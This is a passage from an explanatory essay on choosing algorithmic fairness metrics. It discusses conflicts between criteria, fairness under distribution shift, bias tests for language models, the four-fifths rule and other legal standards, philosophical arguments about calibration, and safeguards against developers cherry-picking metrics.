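| Optum | Long stay or readmission, by sex | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity got worse |

The first two rows describe the same patients. When the outcome was death, reducing unfairness by one criterion increased it by the other, but when the outcome was readmission and the groups were defined by age, fairness improved by both criteria. Base rates may partly explain this difference. The share of patients who died was nearly seven times as high at ages 75 to 89 as at ages 30 to 44, whereas readmission rates ranged only from 4.0% to 5.6% across age groups.

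However, the improvement for readmission has little practical value. Statistical parity violation fell from 0.041 to 0.001, but the model became much worse at ranking patients by risk in every age group. A model that gives everyone nearly the same risk has small gaps on both criteria, so the two criteria did not become compatible in any useful sense.

The results for death by race show a problem with using correlations to choose representative metrics. Penalising statistical parity improved equal opportunity, but penalising equal opportunity made statistical parity worse. Only statistical parity could therefore stand in for the other metric in training, and a correlation coefficient cannot show this because it is the same in both directions.

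Some of the conflicts may come from the training method. When models predicted readmission, the strongest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes slightly increased that violation, from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that methods that impose a criterion as a constraint might produce milder trade-offs. Still, the relationship between criteria changed direction from one outcome to another, which is good evidence against assuming that two criteria relate in the same way for every prediction a hospital makes.

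### When a model moves to a new hospital

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied models applied to populations other than those they were trained on. They trained ten copies of their first model, which identifies skin conditions from photographs, on 12,024 cases from the United States. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's first three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

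With ten copies, the result doesn't depend on a single training run, but all ten were tested on the same Colombian patients, only 128 of whom were women over 65. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew repeated samples of 1,000 people from the same data and found that fairness metrics varied widely between samples, so chance could explain part of the difference between the two countries.

Their second model predicts whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same medical centre. Before any adjustment, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both sets of units, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the gap would have missed a change in how age groups were affected. Patients aged 45 to 64 had worse than average predictions in the general units but better than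 average ones in the cardiac units.

The researchers then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units:

| Metric | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | Fell to 0.00001 | Rose from 0.05 to 0.16 |
| Accuracy gap | Fell from 7 to 0.8 points | Rose from about 7 to 11.4 points |

This is a serious model failure, since the adjustment made the model less fair in the cardiac units than it would have been without it. But it is not a representation failure, because the two gaps fell together in the general units and rose together in the cardiac units, so the hospital could have detected the change in either gap by measuring the other. One adjustment can't establish that the two metrics always agree, but it shows that a model can fail to transfer while the relationship between metrics stays the same.

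### Why some criteria carry over and others do not

Whether a fairness criterion still holds in a new population depends on what differs between that population and the original. Schrouff and colleagues give a sufficient condition for each criterion. The statistical parity gap carries over if people in the same group have the same distribution of features in both populations. The equalized odds gap carries over if people who share both a group and an outcome have the same distribution of features in both populations. The table shows what these conditions imply for an unchanged model.

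| What differs between the populations | Statistical parity | Equalized odds | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Only the base rates within groups | Can fail | Carries over | Can fail |
| Only how outcomes depend on features | Carries over | Can fail | Can fail |
| How features look for a given group and outcome | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

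The first row holds because each rate is calculated within a group, so adding more people of the same kind to that group doesn't change it. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) uses this to interpret the statistical parity gap as the largest change in a model's overall selection rate that a change in the mix of groups can cause. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, and this 40-point drop equals the gap. A model that satisfies statistical parity selects the same share of people whatever the mix of groups.

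Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the second row. An example is a disease that becomes more common in one group while its symptoms stay the same. They prove that a useful model can satisfy statistical parity before and after such a change only if the groups' base rates change in a particular proportion. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, the second group's base rate must change by exactly twice as many percentage points as the first's, which will rarely happen by chance.

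In the simulations, the equalized odds gap stayed at about 0.03 as base rates changed, while the selection gap went from nearly zero to more than 0.2. A hospital that monitored a model using only equalized odds would miss the growing selection gap. If the way doctors assign diagnoses changed instead, as in the third row, the selection gap would stay the same and equalized odds could fail. A short list for monitoring therefore needs metrics that respond to different kinds of change, even if those metrics were closely correlated when the developer trained the model.

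Asiaee and Aryan also propose a way to restore statistical parity without waiting for new outcomes. Their method estimates each group's new base rate from the features of new people, corrects the predicted probabilities and chooses new thresholds. They tested it on versions of Adult resampled to change the base rates. With base rates of 0.20 and 0.25, the method cut the selection gap from 0.149 to 0.004 and reduced accuracy by 0.5 points. With base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, it cut the gap from 0.189 to 0.013 but reduced accuracy by 2.5 points. In a simulation where the groups exchanged base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, restoring statistical parity increased the equalized odds gap from about 0.03 to 0.15.

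These experiments confirm the mathematics, but the researchers built the data so that only base rates would change. Real populations often differ in other ways. Schrouff and colleagues tested which parts of the skin data had changed, using weights to make the US and Colombian patients comparable. The age distribution and the frequency of three conditions differed. Photographs of patients of the same age, sex and condition also differed between the two countries, which puts the Colombian data in the last row of the table. The census results also suggest that states differ in more than their base rates, because otherwise a model that satisfied equal opportunity in one state would satisfy it in all of them, apart from sampling error.

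### A study of disagreement in face recognition

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, measured how much fairness metrics disagree about the same face recognition system, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Alsayed ran two models on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs, and calculated accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates for four groups.

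The photographs have no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z). This grouping is enough to demonstrate the method, but it can't show how the metrics behave for women and men or for people of different races. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), a benchmark of face images in several visual styles, suits that question better because it measures gaps in selection rates and equalized odds between groups defined by sensitive attributes.

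Alsayed summarised the results in a Fairness Disagreement Index, which averages two quantities over every pair of metrics: the difference between their values for each group, after rescaling to a 0–1 scale, and the difference in how they rank the groups. Zero means complete agreement. Over the main range of thresholds, the index was 1.10 to 1.14 for one model and 0.99 to 1.05 for the other, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

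The published figures for the four groups do not support this:

| Names | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three measures put the groups in the same order from best to worst. The high index may come from ranking the raw numbers, even though a high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Applied to this table, Alsayed's formula gives 0.91 with accuracy unchanged, but only 0.02 with accuracy converted into an error rate. The table uses a higher threshold than the main results, so this explanation is likely but not certain. The accuracies also cannot be right, because a group with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 3% must have an accuracy between 95% and 97%, not 90%.

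Even with correct figures, the study would not show any of the three transfer failures, because it uses only one dataset.

### Language models

The same question arises in research on language models, which uses a larger variety of tests. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and showed that 22 metrics were versions of three general formulas. One compares pairs of groups, another compares each group with a background such as the whole population, and the third compares all groups at once. Czarnowska et al. then tested three models built on RoBERTa, an early language model, using sentences that differed only in the group mentioned.

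For one sentiment classifier, a false-negative metric showed a clear bias concerning cisgender people, while the matching false-positive metric showed none, because the classifier treated this group differently only in positive sentences. Czarnowska and colleagues also found that two widely used metrics add up the gaps for all groups without dividing by the number of groups. A dataset with more groups can therefore appear more biased even if the typical gap is the same, which makes comparisons between datasets unreliable.

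For models that write text, the choice of task matters as much as the formula. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared standard tests of gender and occupation bias with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. Among seven models, the one that looked least biased on the standard tests was the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict. The standard results therefore did not carry over to the realistic tasks, although seven models are a small sample. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied stereotypes in Nepal, found that a model's agreement with a stereotype had a weak and often negative relationship with bias in the text it produced.

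According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), earlier studies disagreed on whether bias carries over from a language model to its applications partly because they used different metrics. The paper's researchers used one metric throughout and found that gender bias in Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, kept the same direction for each occupation however they prompted it.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, isolated the effect of question framing by rewriting existing benchmarks in two forms. In one, the model answers a yes-or-no question about a single person, such as whether a school should hire Mary. In the other, it must choose between Mary and James. Their main metric runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference between the groups.

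A forced choice produced much larger gender gaps than separate questions in nearly all tests on ten models. On a benchmark of stereotypes from Reddit, for example, the gap for OSS-120B was 0.06 with separate questions and 0.77 with a forced choice. The difference between the two formats disappeared when the question contained enough information to determine the right answer.

The framing also affected whether benchmarks agreed, even when the models and subject were the same. Benchmarks on similar subjects gave correlated results when models had to choose between groups, but the correlations were seldom significant when models considered one group at a time. One possible reason is that most gaps were close to zero when the questions were separate, which left little variation to correlate.

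## Who should choose the criteria, and on what grounds

Zhang and colleagues observe that relationships among fairness metrics vary with the data, and on that basis they recommend that each dataset determine its own objectives. The observation can be right even if the recommendation is wrong, because a correlation shows that two metrics tend to move together, not whom an error hurts or how badly. The recommendation also needs a premise about which kinds of unfairness matter, and people disagree about that premise and about who should supply it.

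### What a correlation leaves out

Suppose half of an employer's male applicants and 30% of its female applicants are qualified. The employer is considering several hiring models, all of which select 80% of qualified men and 10% of unqualified applicants of each sex. The models differ only in their true positive rate for women, which is the share of qualified women they select.

| TPR for women | TPR gap | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
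|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 45% | 19% | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.0 | 45% | 31% | 0.69 |

Even when two metrics are highly correlated, bringing one to an acceptable value doesn't guarantee that the other reaches one. Over these models, the TPR gap and the selection gap have a correlation of exactly 1, so an algorithm that picks a representative subset would drop one of them. If it kept the TPR gap, the employer would train until that gap reached zero and end up with the model in the last row. The selection gap would have shrunk too, but women would still be selected at only 69% of the men's rate, and US enforcement agencies have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign.

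A subset can also omit the metric that matters most to the people a model scores. Someone who stays in jail because of a mistaken high-risk label is a false positive, and ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned false positive rates. Only six of the 12 lists of frequently selected objectives in Zhang and colleagues' experiments include a comparison of those rates. A defendant could reasonably object to such an omission even if the metric correlated strongly with the others.

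A change can improve a fairness metric while imposing burdens that none of the metrics measure. Dutta and colleagues showed that recording more features for a disadvantaged group can make predictions for that group more accurate. Cooper (2020) objects in *Where Is the Normative Proof?* that this means collecting more data on people who already face more surveillance than others, while the privileged group gives up nothing.

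### A fixed metric in law

If every lender reports the same metric, a regulator can compare lenders with one another and with their own past results. These comparisons may not be possible if each lender's data determines which metric it reports. A fixed metric also lets developers know before they build a model how others will judge it.

The EU's AI Act offers less certainty of this kind. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, point out that the Act defines neither bias nor fairness, although developers of high-risk systems must document how well those systems perform for specific groups. Developers therefore have a technical duty but little guidance on how to meet it. European standards bodies are writing more detailed rules.

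The best-known fixed metric is the four-fifths rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

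Even this simple rule is easy to misstate. Rahman and colleagues correctly use it as a ratio, but Barr and colleagues describe it as a 20% limit on the difference between two groups' chances of acceptance. If an employer hires 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference is only 5 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.5. The ratio also depends on whether it compares hiring or rejection rates. The same employer rejects 90% of men and 95% of women, which gives a ratio of 0.95.

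The rule's future is uncertain because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), one of the agencies behind the guidelines, plans to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had issued no final rule when the article appeared. The EEOC says in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. The law firm Ogletree notes that such an agenda shows what an agency intends to do but does not change existing law.

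The guidelines never had the force of a statute, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment discrimination, lets the EEOC make binding regulations only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. If the EEOC rescinded its guidance, employers would still have to comply with Title VII but would lose one agency's account of how to test for compliance. A fixed metric therefore provides certainty only while the institution that issued it keeps it in place.

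New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The law specifies the metric, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, but sets no minimum ratio. Job applicants can compare published audits, but they have to decide for themselves what ratio is acceptable.

### The argument for calibration

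A legislature can mandate a metric, but some philosophers have asked whether fairness requires any criterion in every setting. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven criteria and argues that only calibration could be required in this way. The argument relies on an imaginary case in which nobody is treated unfairly.

Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as each person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

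| Rate | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm fails statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though it ignores which room each person is in and no other algorithm could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that none of the criteria it fails can be necessary for fairness. It does satisfy calibration, because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room. The rates that the other criteria compare differ between the rooms because room A has mostly clear cases, while everyone in room B is close to the cutoff. The same effect made Garg and colleagues' loan example sensitive to the threshold.

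Hedden accepts that failing another criterion may be evidence of a problem, and does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. The argument is about predictions, and a decision based on a fair prediction can still be unfair. Using different thresholds for different groups may be one remedy.

For these reasons, the argument gives little basis for choosing the metrics in a fixed set. For yes-or-no predictions, the nearest equivalent of calibration is predictive parity, which fails in the coin case. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, adds that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores even when developers make no effort to be fair. A regulator that tested only for calibration would therefore approve many models that reproduce existing disparities.

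### Replies to the coin case

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the coin case differs morally from most predictions about people. Anyone can work out a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly test what one defendant would do if released, so it has to rely on records of similar defendants. The defendant, unlike the owner of a labelled coin, can then complain of not being treated as an individual. Viganò and colleagues argue that predictions based on other people's data may need further conditions to be fair, including limits on how the harm of wrong predictions falls on different groups. If so, the coin case does not rule out equalized odds as one of these conditions.

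This reply shows that the conclusion may not extend to courts and banks, but Hedden's second version of the case is harder to answer. It starts with any perfectly calibrated algorithm for predicting loan defaults, even one trained on other people's records, and assigns the borrowers to two rooms at random. Error rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. The remaining difference is that race and sex, unlike rooms, affect people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. Hedden acknowledges this but argues that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary.

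Supporters of calibration often argue that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions this argument because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 60% of the women and 60% of the men with a score of 0.6 repay their loans. The women with that score might be split equally between those under 30, of whom 40% repay, and those over 30, of whom 80% repay. A 25-year-old woman's estimated chance of repaying is then 60% based on her score and sex, but 40% if her age is also considered. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and calibration by sex gives no reason to prefer the 60% figure.

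A developer also cannot solve the problem by calibrating for every group. As Hu points out, anyone can define a group that contains only the people an imperfect model got wrong, and the scores will not be calibrated for that group. Other group criteria have the same limitation when people use them to make claims about fairness to individuals, so it is not a reason to replace calibration with equalized odds. A law that sets any of these criteria must also specify the groups.

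The choice between calibration and equalized odds may be less stark than the impossibility theorems suggest. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a criterion called Spanning that is weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score satisfies it, and it is compatible with equalized odds even in non-trivial cases.

### Treating the criteria as evidence

Contextualists hold that different criteria are necessary in different settings, rather than the same criteria everywhere or none at all. Fleisher argues that this view is still too strong. Contextualists argue, for example, that when a school gives money to students who are likely to drop out, fairness requires equal false positive rates for Black and white students. But if the school deliberately directs more of the money to Black students to redress past injustice, their false positive rate rises,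 even though the policy seems fair and the setting is otherwise unchanged.

On Fleisher's account, failing a criterion can be strong evidence that a model is unfair, but a fair model may also fail it and an unfair one may pass. An auditor would decide which moral principles apply, gather what is known about the setting, work out what results a fair model would produce there, and compare them with the actual results. The four-fifths rule already treats failure in much the same way, because an employer that fails it can still justify its selection procedure.

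Data affect what an auditor should expect. Suppose consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. Fleisher would expect a fair score to be calibrated. If repayment rates differ between groups, the auditor should then expect, on mathematical grounds, unequal false positive rates, so finding them is not a sign of unfairness.

In pretrial detention, however, Fleisher gives the false positive gap more weight than calibration, because it shows which group suffers more needless imprisonment. The unequal rearrest rates that produce the gap are evidence of past injustice. Barr and colleagues take the opposite view. They consider it widely accepted that equalized odds is the wrong test for COMPAS, because base rates differ. Both sides accept the figures and the algebra, so more records from Florida would not resolve the dispute.

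Fleisher's account also explains why it can be a mistake to train a model to satisfy a criterion. A developer could equalize COMPAS's false positive rates by giving white defendants higher risk scores. The metric would improve, but Black defendants would be no better off and more white defendants would be wrongly labelled high risk. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence of unfairness without addressing the cause. The same risk exists whether a legislator fixed the training objective or an algorithm chose it from the data.

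### Two guides to choosing by context

Decision guides are meant to turn facts about a setting into a choice of metric. One example is the Fairness Compass, a decision tree with nine main questions that Ruf and Detyniecki developed at the insurer AXA and presented in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021). In the table below, precision means PPV and recall means the true positive rate. The last column shows what data can answer and what requires a judgement.

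| Question | Effect of the answer | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a policy to improve a group's representation? | If so, compare selections and ignore true outcomes | Law or values |
| Does that policy mean equal numbers or equal proportions? | With ten women and two men applying, interview two of each, or five women and one man | Values |
| Should the criterion reflect differences in base rates? | If not, use a form of statistical parity | Data measure the difference, values determine the response |
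| Are the true outcomes reliably known? | If not, avoid criteria that use them | Knowledge of how the data arose |
| Does a legitimate factor explain a gap? | If so, compare people with, for example, the same working hours | Data for the effect, values for its legitimacy |
| Do human judgements bias the labels? | If correction fails, use a form of statistical parity | Knowledge of how the data arose |
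| Does fairness depend more on precision or recall? | Precision leads towards predictive parity, recall towards equalized odds | Values |
| Is the output a score or a yes-or-no label? | Scores lead to criteria such as calibration | Design of the system |
| Which errors matter most? | Choose between equalized odds and a version that covers one error rate | Values |

The question about base rates shows how closely data and values can be linked. A university can calculate the gap in exam results between two ethnic groups, but it may not be able to tell from the records whether the gap reflects unequal opportunities or whether admissions should correct for it. By contrast, Ruf and Detyniecki consider it obvious that a diagnostic tool should reflect that 99% of breast cancers occur in women.

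The flowchart by Barr and colleagues has twelve criteria. Three concern the data: whether they are suspected to be biased, whether base rates are equal, and whether positive and negative outcomes are balanced. Four concern the design: the type of model, the form of its output, whether its threshold is fixed, and whether a measure of similarity between individuals exists. One concerns whether the user wants to assess the data or the predictions. The other four depend on law or values: whether equal representation is required, whether to prioritize precision or recall, whether to focus on false positives or false negatives, and whether fairness matters more for the positive or negative class.

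The guides can lead to different criteria for the same dataset. Suppose a lender's older borrowers are good risks more often than its younger ones, as in German Credit. The lender has reliable repayment records and worries most about rejecting people who would repay. The Compass leads to equal opportunity if the lender accepts the difference between age groups as real, and to statistical parity if it attributes the difference to past discrimination. If the difference is substantial and has no apparent causal reason, Barr and colleagues recommend avoiding yes-or-no metrics, so the lender would instead compare how well its scores rank people within each age group.

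They support this advice with an example about thieves. Professionals have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs have a 10% chance, and a model labels only professionals high-risk. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The false positive rate is 53% in the first group and 1% in the second, even though the model applies the same sensible rule to everyone. But someone in the first group who would not reoffend still has a 53% chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk. If a court switched to a metric for scores, it would stop measuring that risk but would not reduce it.

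The guides also differ on biased data. Ruf and Detyniecki advise against criteria that rely on true outcomes when the labels are unreliable. Barr and colleagues recommend group metrics over individual ones when they suspect bias, because group metrics compare predictions with outcomes. That comparison does not help if the recorded outcomes are the source of the bias, as arrests might be. Barr and colleagues accept that their flowchart may miss bias in the data and that detecting it may require causal methods.

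Neither guide covers how metrics correlate or identifies the groups to compare. Analysing the data may reveal groups that a list written in advance would miss. Most studies of bias begin with groups already known to face discrimination. Barr and colleagues describe one exception, in which Watkins (2023) searched for clusters of badly treated people and found a group, later labelled "workers", that nobody had thought to check. They connect this with a warning from Selbst and colleagues (2019) about designers who use a familiar technical tool and overlook problems it does not fit.

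### Asking the people affected

If part of the choice has to depend on values, a developer could ask people what they value. In the framework by Rahman and colleagues, each stakeholder assigns weights to the eight metrics, and training maximises the weighted total along with accuracy.

In the health example, care providers want patients with similar needs to receive similar predictions, while public health officials want equal average predictions across groups. With all the weight on it, the providers' metric reaches 0.91 and the officials' reaches 0.96, where 1 is parity. With equal weights, the providers' metric falls by 0.10 to 0.81 and the officials' by only 0.03 to 0.93, so equal weights do not guarantee equal sacrifice. This is a good use of evidence about a particular dataset, because both parties can see how much they would lose in a compromise before they agree to it.

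No providers or officials took part in the study. Rahman and colleagues inferred these groups' preferences from earlier literature and call them hypothetical. The study demonstrates a way to combine preferences, but it is not evidence of what anyone prefers. Rahman and colleagues plan to study how real stakeholders interpret the trade-offs.

Srivastava and colleagues surveyed people about which mathematical definition best matched their sense of fairness, and the answers were closest to statistical parity. They argued that the best definition for a given setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in it. Cooper objects that this assumes people are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. The long dispute over affirmative action in the United States suggests otherwise. A majority might also prefer a criterion that harms a minority, so Cooper suggests giving more weight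 to the community that a system affects most. That requires deciding who belongs to the community, which a larger survey would not settle.

### Picking the metric that a model passes

A developer who is free to choose the fairness metric can abuse that freedom by testing many and reporting one that the model passes. In *Fair Enough*, the results for Titanic were the least fair overall but still counted as fair by seven of the 26 metrics, and a developer could have reported any of those. Barr and colleagues add that a developer can adjust the threshold to favour a particular metric, and they expect disputes in which a developer and a regulator both have a defensible case.

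Developers can still influence the choice of fairness criteria when an algorithm selects the subset, because the result depends on the correlation threshold, the type of model, the groups and how the dataset was prepared. They could try several combinations of these, keep the most convenient subset and truthfully say that an algorithm selected it.

One safeguard is to choose the criteria before seeing the results. The online version of the Fairness Compass lets users record their path through the tree and the reason for each answer, and Ruf and Detyniecki recommend sharing this record with the people affected. A record written afterwards could justify a choice made for other reasons, so the developer would need to send the record to a regulator or auditor before testing. The developer could examine base rates and correlations on one part of the data, commit to the criteria, and test the model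 on another part. Cooper recommends stating value assumptions openly and varying them to see whether the conclusions change. The lender above could report its results with and without the assumption that the difference between age groups is legitimate.

Another safeguard is to report every metric. Barr and colleagues consider it impractical to analyse all of them for every system because of the expertise required, but publishing the numbers is much easier than interpreting them. For a yes-or-no classifier and two groups, the eight counts in the two confusion matrices give all the usual group metrics. With those counts, anyone could check a lender's chosen metric against the ones it left out. Checking calibration would also require the scores. Even a full set of metrics would not determine which failures are serious.

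A third approach is a fixed core with additions for each dataset. A law or an agreement with affected groups would specify a few metrics that every developer must report, such as selection rates, both error rates and PPV. Developers could add a metric that conflicts with the core, or a group it doesn't list, based on analysis of the dataset, but they could not remove anything. Reports would remain comparable, and a high correlation between metrics would no longer be a reason to drop a required one.

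A core set of criteria that every model had to pass would be harder to design, because the criteria may conflict. The employer in the first example could meet the four-fifths rule by recognising about 97% of qualified women instead of 80%, but this would open a TPR gap of 17 percentage points in women's favour. It could also meet the rule by recognising only about 68% of qualified men, which would help no women. The data are enough to calculate both options, but the employer or a legislator would have to decide whether either is better than failing to meet the rule.
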